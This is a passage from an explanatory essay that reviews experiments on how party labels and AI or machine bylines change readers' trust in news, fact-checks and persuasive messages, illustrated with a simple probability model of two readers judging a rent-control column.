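| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, parties named | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, parties named | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Without labels, both groups preferred the policy that fitted their usual views. With labels, both preferred the policy their party supported. But each policy was labelled as supported by the party that would normally prefer the other one, so people may have considered the content and given the label more weight. Better evidence on whether they ignored the content comes from an experiment in which Cohen paired each policy with each label. Averaged across the labels, liberals preferred the generous policy by only about 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 when they saw no label.

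The students still read the policy details, since the conservatives remembered about ten of them with or without labels. They also said the details had influenced them much more than their party's position had. Asking readers whether an author's name affected them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Cohen measured support for policies, and participants did not rate the author of the report. He came closest to measuring credibility in an experiment in which 49 liberal students read arguments for a job training programme. Students who were told that Democrats opposed the programme rated vague arguments for it as weak, while students who were not told any party's position rated the same arguments as strong. Both groups rated arguments based on scientific evidence as equally strong. But learning that Democrats opposed the programme lowered support for it whichever kind of argument the students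 had read, so a party's position could change their opinion without making the text seem less convincing.

Some of this may have been reasonable. A liberal who learns that nearly all Democrats in Congress support a harsh policy might suspect the report left something out. The samples were also small, and Cohen chose committed partisans and invented the policies.

In a much larger experiment, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested whether a message persuaded people less if they also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The experiment used 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 current policy issues. The leader's position influenced people's attitudes, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not people learned it.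 Rand says in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the arguments as "two separate pieces of evidence". Brailey and Kelly reproduced the results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that they held up under additional checks.

Both sets of experiments found that party labels change opinions, but they differ on whether the labels also stop people from using other information. This may be because Cohen's students had to work out for themselves what an unfamiliar policy meant, while Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave people explicit arguments about current issues. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), an experiment found that clear policy information made people less likely to follow their party, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

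Research on COVID-19 also found a difference between the effects of a source's competence and its political side. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) found that endorsements by partisan figures often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement divided them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often increased intentions to follow health advice and rarely divided people. These experiments also measured intentions, not trust in the people who gave the advice.

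### Sources that argue against their own side

Knowing an author's side can also narrow the gap in trust between readers. Suppose the columnist belongs to a party that supports rent control. An unreliable member of that party would rarely claim that rent control reduces the housing supply, so Daniel's trust should rise from 0.5 to 0.67, as it did for a claim that careless writers hardly ever make. Ruth's should rise to 0.89, only 0.22 higher than Daniel's.

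*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) provides a partial test. Lee, Seo and colleagues showed 216 Americans real and fake headlines in the form of Facebook posts. The fake ones carried a correction from a "Blue Fact-Checker", one from a "Red Fact-Checker" or none. Corrections from either side reduced belief in the false headlines, especially when the headline suited the person's own politics. Conservatives were particularly responsive when a liberal fact-checker corrected a false story that favoured liberals.

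That last result fits the calculation, because a biased liberal fact-checker would have left such a story uncorrected. But liberals showed no corresponding effect. Lee and colleagues had no group that saw a correction without a party label, so their experiment shows that partisan corrections work, but not whether they would have worked better or worse from a fact-checker with no known politics. The main outcome was again belief in the headline.

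Earlier results were mixed. Clayton and colleagues report that Berinsky (2015) found a Republican most effective at correcting rumours about the health care law passed under Obama, which Republicans might be expected to oppose. In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), corrections of Trump's false statements came from Democrats, Republicans or a nonpartisan website. According to Lee and colleagues, the source made a difference only to Republicans who didn't support Trump, and these Republicans responded best to corrections from their own party.

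### Ratings of the messenger

Experiments that measure only opinions will miss much of a label's effect if it changes trust more than opinions. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) measured both. Americans read about solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it, from a messenger in their own party or the other one. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted the Republican messenger 1.03 points more than the Democratic one, and Democrats trusted the Democratic messenger 1.26 points more than the Republican one. In each group, support for geoengineering differed by only about 0.4 points between the two messengers. The label therefore affected trust about three times as much as opinions, though a comparison between allies and rivals can't show whether the label raised trust in allies or lowered trust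 in rivals.

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked about 3,300 American and British partisans to write down their position on the political issue that mattered most to them. The participants then read a counterargument, written by a language model, from what appeared to be another social media user. That user supported their party, supported the rival party or mentioned no party.

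The user's party did not significantly change people's position, how certain they were of it, or how open they were to other views. People thought users from the rival party were more extreme, but there was no significant evidence that they thought those users were less well informed or argued less well. What the user wrote mattered more. People thought the user was better informed and argued better when the counterargument used evidence instead of emotion, and when it was respectful.

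Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that once people know someone's position on an issue, learning the person's party has little further effect on their trust. Daniel, for example, can already tell from the column that the columnist disagrees with him about rent control. Fewer people have a settled view on geoengineering, so readers may have relied more on the messenger's party when judging arguments about it. The results of the debate experiment suggest that a party label adds little to people's distrust of an opponent. They can't show whether it adds to people's trust in someone who agrees with them, because every participant read an argument against their own view.

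*When research is me-search* (2021) tested readers with favourable and unfavourable views of a topic and measured credibility directly. Participants learned about Dr. Lohr, a researcher studying veganism who was either personally affected by the topic or not, and rated how credible they expected the findings to be. Being personally affected raised the expected credibility among people who viewed veganism favourably (standardized effect 0.18) and lowered it among those who viewed it unfavourably (−0.32). Disclosing the personal connection therefore widened the gap between the two groups, mainly by increasing distrust.

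The participants hadn't seen any findings, so they probably guessed what Dr. Lohr would conclude from the personal connection. Someone reading a finished column can see its conclusion, so they may learn less from being told which side its author is on.

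## What happens when readers are told the author is a machine

If the columnist advises a party that Daniel opposes, he has an easy reason to dismiss the column. If the byline instead says that a news algorithm wrote it, he has less reason to suspect the author's motives. So if he rejected the column mainly because he thought the writer was slanting it, his rating should rise toward Ruth's.

Researchers who study automated news have often made this prediction. It relies on the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that what a machine produces is objective, accurate and unbiased. Many of the experiments that tested it took place before most people had used a chatbot, so their results may not reflect how readers see machines now.

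### The machine heuristic

Sundar (2008) argues in *The MAIN Model* that because there is far too much online information to check, people judge it by cues, such as the look of a page. Each cue brings a rule of thumb to mind. When a machine seems to have picked a news story, the rule is that it must have picked without ideological bias. Sundar based this on an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass, in which people rated identical news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them.

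This is a narrow basis for predictions about AI authors. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) reports that the computer in the experiment improved ratings of quality but not of credibility. The computer also only selected stories, and people may believe a machine can sort articles fairly without believing it can argue fairly about rent control. Sundar expected the heuristic to weaken when a machine looks or behaves like a person, as chatbots now do.

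The reliability formula can quantify this prediction. Suppose Daniel thinks unreliable columnists usually repeat what landlords say, and gives such a columnist a 0.8 probability of making the claim. If he starts at even odds that the columnist is reliable, his trust should fall to 0.20 after he reads the column. If he starts at the same odds for a machine author but thinks an unreliable machine would be as likely to deny the claim as to make it, his trust should fall only to 0.29. Ruth suspects neither author of a slant, so her trust rises to 0.62 in both cases. The machine label shrinks the gap between them from 0.42 to 0.33 because Daniel's trust falls less.

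### One article with two bylines

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) tested the prediction with a crossed design in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* Participants read a short article that argued either for or against gender-neutral language in Germany, a subject on which opinion is divided. The researchers kept the wording of the two versions as similar as possible by adding or removing negations. A person had written both versions, but half of the participants read that the author was a news algorithm. Participants rated the article's message credibility by scoring how accurate, authentic and believable it was on a scale from 1 to 7.

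The main analysis covered the 394 people who were for or against gender-neutral language. Agreeing with the article raised its rating by 1.16 points. The author label made no detectable difference to the average rating, but it did change the gap between readers who agreed and readers who disagreed. Average effects of machine labels are often small. Waddell found no significant difference between human and AI authors on nine of eleven measures, and *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that the label didn't significantly change how far policy messages moved people's views.

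Wischnewski and Krämer's second regression model predicts each rating by adding up several terms. It codes the author as 1 for AI and 2 for human, and the reader as 1 for agreeing and 2 for disagreeing. Two of the terms involve agreement:

−0.10 × reader code − 0.64 × author code × reader code

Going from agreement to disagreement raises the reader code by one, so the predicted rating changes by −0.10 − 0.64 × author code:

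- for the AI author, −0.10 − 0.64 × 1 = −0.74;
- for the human author, −0.10 − 0.64 × 2 = −1.38.

Disagreement lowered the human author's credibility by about 1.38 points and the AI author's by 0.74, so the AI label cut the belief-consistency effect by nearly half. That reduction of about 0.64 points has a standard error of 0.24, so it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 points.

For readers with an average opinion of machines, the same model predicts that those who agree with the article rate it 0.42 points lower when it is attributed to an AI rather than a human, and that those who disagree rate it 0.22 points higher. When Wischnewski and Krämer compared the ratings directly, only the drop among agreeing readers was statistically significant. They had predicted instead that the AI label would make disagreeing readers more trusting. Those readers seem to have found the article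 about equally unconvincing whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

Wischnewski and Krämer also asked whether agreeing readers trusted the article too much or disagreeing readers trusted it too little. Every group was told who wrote the article, so the researchers used participants with no opinion on gender-neutral language as the baseline. Disagreeing readers rated the article about the same as these neutral readers did, but agreeing readers rated it higher, under both labels. Wischnewski and Krämer conclude that people overtrust articles they agree with, and that the AI label partly corrects this.

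Neutral readers are an imperfect standard, however. On the published estimates, their ratings could still differ from those of disagreeing readers by almost a full point, so opponents may distrust the article somewhat. Some of the extra trust among agreeing readers may also be justified, since someone with good reasons for an opinion also has reasons to find an article that shares it believable.

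The results give the machine heuristic only partial support. Participants also rated how much they agreed that machines work objectively, accurately and without bias or error. According to the second model, each additional point of agreement on a seven-point scale raised the rating of the AI's article by 0.34 points and the human's by 0.08. So people who believed in the heuristic trusted the AI more. But there was no sign that the AI label shrank the gap more for them than for others, as it should have if the heuristic explained the effect.

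### Less biased but also less expert

The heuristic may be only part of what people think about machines. Waddell describes an experiment by Liu and Wei (2019) in which people saw news as more objective when it was attributed to a machine, but as showing more expertise when it was attributed to a person. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* similarly reports that people trusted human journalists more but saw AI journalists as less biased.

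An experiment Waddell published in 2019 suggests how two opinions of machine authors, that they are less biased and that they are less human, might offset each other. People read political stories attributed to Fox News or MSNBC. Stories attributed to a machine seemed less biased, which indirectly raised their credibility. According to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), the same experiment found that stories written by a person and a machine together also seemed less biased, but their author seemed less human, which lowered credibility. These indirect effects come from statistical models of how people's ratings relate to one another, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of credibility ratings under different author labels.

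If readers think a machine is both less slanted and less competent, the formula produces something close to what Wischnewski and Krämer found. Suppose Ruth and Daniel give the human columnist a 50% chance of being reliable and the machine 30%, and Daniel still suspects only the human of favouring landlords. After reading the column, Ruth's trust is 0.62 for the human and 0.41 for the machine, while Daniel's is 0.20 and 0.15. The gap between them shrinks from 0.42 to 0.26, mostly because Ruth trusts the machine less. For Daniel, the machine's lower competence and lack of slant nearly cancel out. I chose these numbers to match the result, so the example shows only that the explanation is possible.

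A newspaper that put an AI byline on such a column would therefore win over few readers who disagree with the column and lose some trust among those who agree. In an experiment by Jia and Johnson (2021), which Wischnewski and Krämer describe, people likewise preferred news they agreed with to come from a human author rather than an AI.

### Fact-checks by experts, crowds and AI

In experiments on fact-checking, the partisan gap was smaller when the fact-check was attributed to an AI, and in at least one, people who disliked the verdict seem to have become more accepting of it. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) ran an experiment with 645 Americans (summarized by the Institute for PR). Participants read a social media post with false information about Democrats or Republicans, then a message correcting it. A label attributed the correction to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or human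 experts working with an AI.

Most partisans dislike corrections that clear the other party of an accusation, and they rated such corrections as less credible. Labeling the corrections as coming from AI or a crowd significantly reduced this bias, but it remained evident under the expert and hybrid labels. Average credibility was still almost the same for the AI (3.89) and the human experts (3.86).

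The machine heuristic can't be the whole explanation, because attributing the correction to a crowd also reduced the bias. The AI and crowd labels, which both reduced it, were the only ones that didn't mention human experts. Partisans may suspect experts of taking sides, even when the experts work with an AI. No group saw the correction without a label, so it's also possible that the AI and crowd labels had no effect and that mentioning experts increased the bias.

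Similarly, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, found that labels crediting COVID-19 corrections to an AI or a consensus of users reduced partisan bias compared with labels crediting human experts.

*Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) extended this to other scientific subjects. As the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications describes the experiment, participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that accused one of the parties of wrongdoing, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. They then read a fact-check that cited either human scientists or an AI. Party loyalty had less influence on how credible they found the AI's fact-check. They were more likely to call it objective, balanced and trustworthy even when it cleared the other party, and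 they put less trust in false stories that suited their own side.

In the fact-checking experiments, the AI label seems to have helped with unwelcome messages, but it had no detectable benefit for the article on gender-neutral language. People may think a machine is better suited to checking a fact than to arguing for a policy. The human authors also differed, and a partisan may be more suspicious of scientists who rule on a political dispute than of an unknown journalist. Moon worked on all three fact-checking experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. An AI label also doesn't remove the effect completely. Everyone in Amaddio and colleagues' studies knew that the fact-checker was automated, but in the larger one, people who disliked its verdict still rated it as less reliable.

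### Machine authors and the hostile media effect

If people see bias in balanced news because they distrust journalists, a machine author should make the same story seem fairer. Cloudy and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a Facebook preview of a story about abortion. The preview showed only a neutral headline promising eight key findings from a new report. Attributing the story to an AI made people see machines as more objective, and people who saw machines that way tended to perceive less hostile bias.

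A headline like this contains no arguments for either side to object to. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* describes two experiments in which people read a full article on gun regulation, with equal numbers of arguments for and against. The article supposedly came from *USA Today*, and its byline named a journalist, an AI, or both working together. The first experiment, in September 2022, had 408 American participants, and the second, that November, had 789.

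In both experiments, people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI saw less bias against their own side when they thought an AI had written the article. People who liked AI saw about as much bias under either byline. The researchers had expected perceived bias to fall most among people who liked AI, as the machine heuristic would suggest. A byline shared by a journalist and an AI had no effect on average in either experiment. Chung and colleagues found something similar for fact-checks by experts and AI together.

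Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, asked 511 Americans to rate 15 headlines about Donald Trump, of which five were against him, five were neutral and five were in his favour. A language model had rewritten real headlines so that the same story could appear with different slants. The byline named a reporter called Jim Richard, an algorithm, or both, depending on the group.

Participants rated the slant of each headline from −5 (strongly against Trump) to +5 (strongly in favour). Trump's opponents always saw the headlines as more favourable to him than his supporters did. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

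| | Reporter | Algorithm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines against Trump | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Neutral headlines | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Headlines in favour of Trump | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The gap was larger under the algorithm's byline in every row, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. The differences between bylines could be due to chance, since Jia and Liu found no significant interaction for headlines against Trump (*p* = 0.85) or those in his favour (*p* = 0.12). Only 148 participants supported Trump, which made the estimates imprecise. Still, the results don't suggest that the algorithm's byline made partisans more even-handed.

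A machine byline may help people recognize a balanced article as balanced but not make a slanted headline seem neutral. The quality of the headlines may also have mattered. The language model wrote some clumsy ones, such as "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings", and Jia and Liu left them unedited to avoid adding their own bias. Readers who thought a reporter had written this headline may have judged it differently from readers who thought an algorithm had.

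### AI compared with partisan news outlets

People in these experiments read whatever the researchers gave them, but outside an experiment they can choose. An AI source will therefore help them hear the other side only if they are willing to read it. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of the options at once to measure how much each affects people's choices.

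Each of the 2,011 American participants saw five pairs of invented social media posts. Each post had a headline and was attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or "AI News", a made-up outlet that supposedly published stories without human involvement. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The table shows how often people chose a post from each source. If the source didn't matter, every figure would be about 50%.

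| | More trustworthy | Would rather read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Zoizner and colleagues found no significant difference in trust or willingness to read between AI News and an outlet on the other side, although they had expected people to prefer AI News. The result held for both divisive topics, such as abortion, and less divisive ones, such as infrastructure. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI News about as low as the opposing outlet.

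Zoizner and colleagues never showed Fox News with a headline that favoured Democrats or MSNBC with one that favoured Republicans, so some of the friendly outlet's advantage came from its headlines. After the researchers accounted for the headlines and other features, people were still 15 percentage points more likely to trust a post from a friendly outlet than one from AI News. But AI News was also the only outlet that nobody had heard of. German students in an earlier experiment trusted invented outlets much less than real ones, so people may have distrusted AI News partly because its name was unfamiliar.

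The experiment partly avoids this problem because it varied the author separately from the outlet. Some posts from the familiar outlets stated that an AI had generated the article, while others named a journalist or no author. Overall, people were 11 points more likely to trust a post with a human author than one with an AI author. When the author was an AI, people still trusted outlets on their own side more, but they no longer preferred to read them. However, trusting an outlet is different from agreeing with an article, since a Democrat may trust MSNBC because of its record, whatever the headline says.

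### Hearing the other side from a machine

The most favourable results for AI come from Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*. They ran four experiments with more than 2,000 people in total, giving everyone a message that contradicted their views and changing only its stated source. The first two experiments were about universal healthcare. In one, participants believed the message came from either ChatGPT or another participant, and in the other, from either ChatGPT or an expert on the subject. The table shows average ratings.

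| | Biased | Informative | Trying to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

People thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either the expert or the other participant. The differences in perceived bias and persuasive intent were larger for the expert than for the other participant. This makes sense if people suspect experts who disagree with them of bias because they can't attribute the disagreement to ignorance. People seem not to have suspected ChatGPT of either bias or ignorance.

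In the third experiment, participants were more receptive to a message about vaccination from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, than from a social media influencer. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information. In the fourth, people who thought a message about gun control came from an AI model felt warmer towards their political opponents than people who thought it came from an advocacy group (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). Tormala told Stanford GSB that the researchers expected AI to do well because people believe it isn't trying to persuade them, isn't inherently biased and has access to a lot of information.

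None of the four experiments included a message that participants agreed with, so they can't show whether the AI label shrinks the belief-consistency effect. If people also found messages they agreed with more credible from ChatGPT, the gap between those messages and ones they disagreed with might stay the same. An AI could also look better than the human sources without seeming especially neutral, because an advocacy group exists to persuade people and an influencer isn't an obvious authority on vaccines. The experiments had no unlabelled message for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from distrust of the human sources.

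A more recent experiment found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in each case. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to be more persuasive, citing work by Lu and colleagues.

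Participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points out of 100 when they knew they were debating an AI, and by 13 when they thought they were debating a person. They also saw the AI as less neutral than a person and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. The lower perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic saw the AI as more neutral, but not by enough to make it seem more neutral than a person overall.

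Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that they were talking to a human. These may have been the most suspicious participants, and similar people stayed in the AI group. The excluded participants had started out about as confident in the conspiracy theory as the rest, which makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out. A machine that keeps arguing in a debate may also seem more determined to persuade than one that sends a single message.

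An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same method with conspiracy theories in general and found no difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more sensitive subject, and that people may have become warier of AI after disappointing experiences with chatbots and years of negative news coverage. If people have become warier, the results from 2021 and 2022 describe readers who knew machines mostly for sorting news and writing sports reports. Nobody has repeated Wischnewski and Krämer's experiment at intervals to see whether the gap changes as opinions of AI change.

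Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal advice comes closest, among recent experiments, to a crossed test. The AI label lowered moral trust, but affirmation made people feel more in the right about equally under either label.

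## When a machine label changes little or the machine seems partisan

Cheng and colleagues tested the AI label on personal advice. In a larger experiment, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four government policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another read that a "policy expert" had written it, and a third read nothing about the author.

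About 95% of the AI-label group and 89% of the human-label group believed the label. On average, the messages moved people's support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Support moved 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). This comparison is more relevant to laws that require AI labels, because most human-written text would still carry no label. The labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate people found the message.

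### What an average of zero can hide

These averages don't show whether the label changed the belief-consistency effect. In Wischnewski and Krämer's crossed experiment, the AI label barely changed the average rating but nearly halved that effect.

Gallegos and colleagues did not compare the label's effect on supporters and opponents, which they would have needed to do to check for this. They asked about support before people read the message, but used the answers only to measure change and to adjust for different starting points. They also tested whether the label's effect varied by party, knowledge of the topic, experience with AI, education and age, and found a difference only for age. Older people moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human one (0.46 to 5.80).

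Party is the closest thing to a measure of prior belief here, and it made no detectable difference. But the researchers chose policies that don't divide the parties, because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. Being a Republican, for example, is a poor guide to what someone thinks about paying student athletes. Few people would suspect an expert of taking sides on such a question, so there was little suspicion for the AI label to remove.

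Even a direct comparison of supporters and opponents would have been imprecise. Gallegos and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the label's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 6 points to be detected as reliably. That is more than half the effect of the messages themselves.

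### Counting studies of AI-written news

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of how people respond to news when they think an AI wrote it or helped write it. They could determine the direction of the effect on credibility in 28 studies and on trust in 15. The table shows how many studies had each result.

| Effect of AI authorship | Credibility | Trust |
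|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 0 |
| Lower | 5 | 4 |
| No effect | 8 | 6 |
| Mixed, or dependent on conditions | 9 | 5 |

Licenji and Hoxha counted results because the studies differed too much to pool, and a count can make a small effect look like no effect. The median study had about 336 participants. If AI authorship lowered credibility by a tenth of a standard deviation, a study of that size, split equally between two bylines, would detect the drop only about 15% of the time. Zoizner and colleagues report that two meta-analyses, which combine effect sizes instead of counting results, found a small but significant preference for human-written news.

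The mixed results are more relevant to the belief-consistency effect, but only nine of the 47 studies explicitly tested whether the effect of AI authorship depended on other factors, such as readers' politics. Licenji and Hoxha conclude that it is more likely to do so when the topic is politically divisive, because readers then interpret the byline in light of their existing commitments. They base this partly on two experiments with different results. Cloudy and colleagues found that people who saw machines as objective tended to see less hostile bias in a story attributed to an AI, while Jia and Liu found, if anything, a wider partisan gap under an algorithm's byline. A "conditional" result therefore doesn't mean that an AI byline narrows the partisan gap.

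Six studies found that AI authorship increased credibility, but none found that it clearly increased trust. The questions about credibility often concerned the article, while those about trust could concern the author, the newspaper or how it produces news. Ruth might find an AI-written column accurate and still think that a newspaper should have a person responsible for what it prints. Daniel could object for the same reason, which would lower both their ratings without changing the gap between them.

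### Fact-checks and conspiracy theories

An AI label can also change how biased a text seems without changing what people believe. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 people. Participants read fact-checks that they thought were written by humans, written by AI, or written by humans and retrieved automatically by AI. The fact-checks helped participants tell true claims from false ones even when they knew AI was involved and didn't particularly like it.

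Republicans sometimes saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved, but the effect wasn't consistent. It would make sense if Republicans are more suspicious of human fact-checkers than Democrats are, because an AI label could then remove more suspicion. Whether or not AI was involved, the fact-checks had no significant effect on how people felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought those politicians were.

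An AI's fact-check may not convince conservatives even if they see less bias in it. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes an experiment in which people in two countries judged true and false news posts checked by an AI, a person or nobody. The AI's fact-checks worked mostly for progressives. The experiment measured how believable people found the posts and whether they would share or discuss them, so it doesn't contradict the finding that some Republicans saw less bias.

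In the study by Ballot and colleagues, the AI label seems to have increased suspicion, but the chatbot still changed some people's minds. All the participants had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines, and all but a control group debated a conspiracy theory they had said they believed. Among those who knew they were debating an AI, 12% went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group, who talked to the chatbot about the fire service. So did 18% of those who thought they were debating a human, but the difference between 12% and 18% could be chance.

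Participants felt that the replies threatened their self-image more when they thought an AI had written them. Ballot and colleagues had expected people to worry less about losing face in front of a machine. They had used a language model to make the replies sound human under both labels, which also made the replies less polite. People may have expected a chatbot to be more polite and taken its bluntness worse than they would have from a person.

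Within the AI-label group, people who thought highly of AI changed their minds more. It's unclear whether the attitude or the persuasion came first, because the researchers asked about attitudes to AI only after the debate. Participants may have formed a low opinion of AI because it had just argued against something they firmly believed, which would be a belief-consistency effect. But this wouldn't explain why the AI seemed less neutral than the supposed humans, since both argued against the same kinds of belief.

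### Warning people that ChatGPT is biased

If a machine has an advantage because people think it doesn't take sides, it should lose that advantage when they think it does. A chatbot can seem partisan just by disagreeing with people. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the chatbots that argued against them as highly biased. Politicians can also make AI seem partisan. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke" and has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats say that AI reproduces the biases in its training data.

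*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, about an economic misconception they held. One misconception was that rent control is good for the amount and quality of affordable housing, which is close to Daniel's view. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among academic economists without making anything up.

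Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank screen. A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A fourth read a stronger version, which added true political details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

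The table shows how far agreement with the misconception fell during the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The last column gives the loss of persuasion compared with the control group, with its 95% interval.

| | Fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Stronger partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning that AI can be biased, so the direction of the supposed bias mattered. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% of the control group completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the warnings reduced persuasion.

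The reliability formula can produce a loss of about this size without any motivated reasoning. Suppose Daniel puts the probability that rent control reduces housing supply at 0.20 and gives ChatGPT even odds of being reliable. If he thinks an unreliable chatbot would be as likely to deny the claim as to make it, hearing it from ChatGPT should raise his belief to 0.43. If a warning convinces him that an unreliable chatbot would make the claim 80% of the time, his belief should rise only to 0.36, an increase about 30% smaller. His trust in ChatGPT should then fall to 0.20, as it did for the columnist he suspected of repeating what landlords say, instead of 0.29.

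DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning fits their results best. They used a language model to compare transcripts of the conversations, and found that people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of having become more dismissive. Taber and Lodge's students also objected to unwelcome arguments. But people who have just read that a source is slanted have good reason to question it, so we would expect careful readers to argue more too.

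The warnings had more effect than party labels did in an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, where messages were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their party's leader disagreed. The warnings gave people a reason to doubt the source of the arguments, while a leader's opinion is separate from the arguments themselves. Open hostility may reduce persuasion even more. In an experiment described by DiGiuseppe and Robison, information about the health care law passed under Obama changed opinions by 6 percentage points under ordinary conditions, but by only 3 points when the researchers had reinforced people's party identities and presented the information rudely.

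ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect even after the stronger warning, so people don't have to see a chatbot as neutral to learn from it. The experiment can't show whether a human adviser would have lost as much influence, because no participants talked to a person. The warning also slightly reduced people's general trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). The drop in willingness could matter more outside an experiment, where people can avoid a chatbot they expect to disagree with them.

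ChatGPT argued against everyone's existing view, so the experiment also doesn't show what the warnings do to the belief-consistency effect. The formula predicts that they could increase it. Suppose Ruth also believes that ChatGPT is biased against her side, and thinks an unreliable version would have only a 20% chance of claiming that rent control reduces supply. When ChatGPT makes the claim, her trust should rise to 0.80 instead of 0.62. Daniel's trust would be 0.20, so the gap between them would be 0.60, compared with 0.33 if neither suspected a bias. These figures assume that the warning doesn't lower their trust before ChatGPT answers, though it probably would.

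### Whether labels help people spot bad arguments

When an AI label lowers people's ratings of a text, it may have made them more careful, or it may just have made them rate everything lower. To tell the difference, researchers need to test the label on both good and bad arguments. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 Americans read 32 comments on news stories and rate the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should stick to their traditional fear of snakes because it had long saved lives.

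Each participant saw all the comments under one label or with no label. People had written all the comments with help from AI, whatever their label. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
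| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People who thought a human had written the comments were much worse at telling good reasoning from bad than people who saw the AI label. People who saw no label did about as well as those who saw the AI label, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. The human label had therefore made people less careful, rather than the AI label making them more careful.

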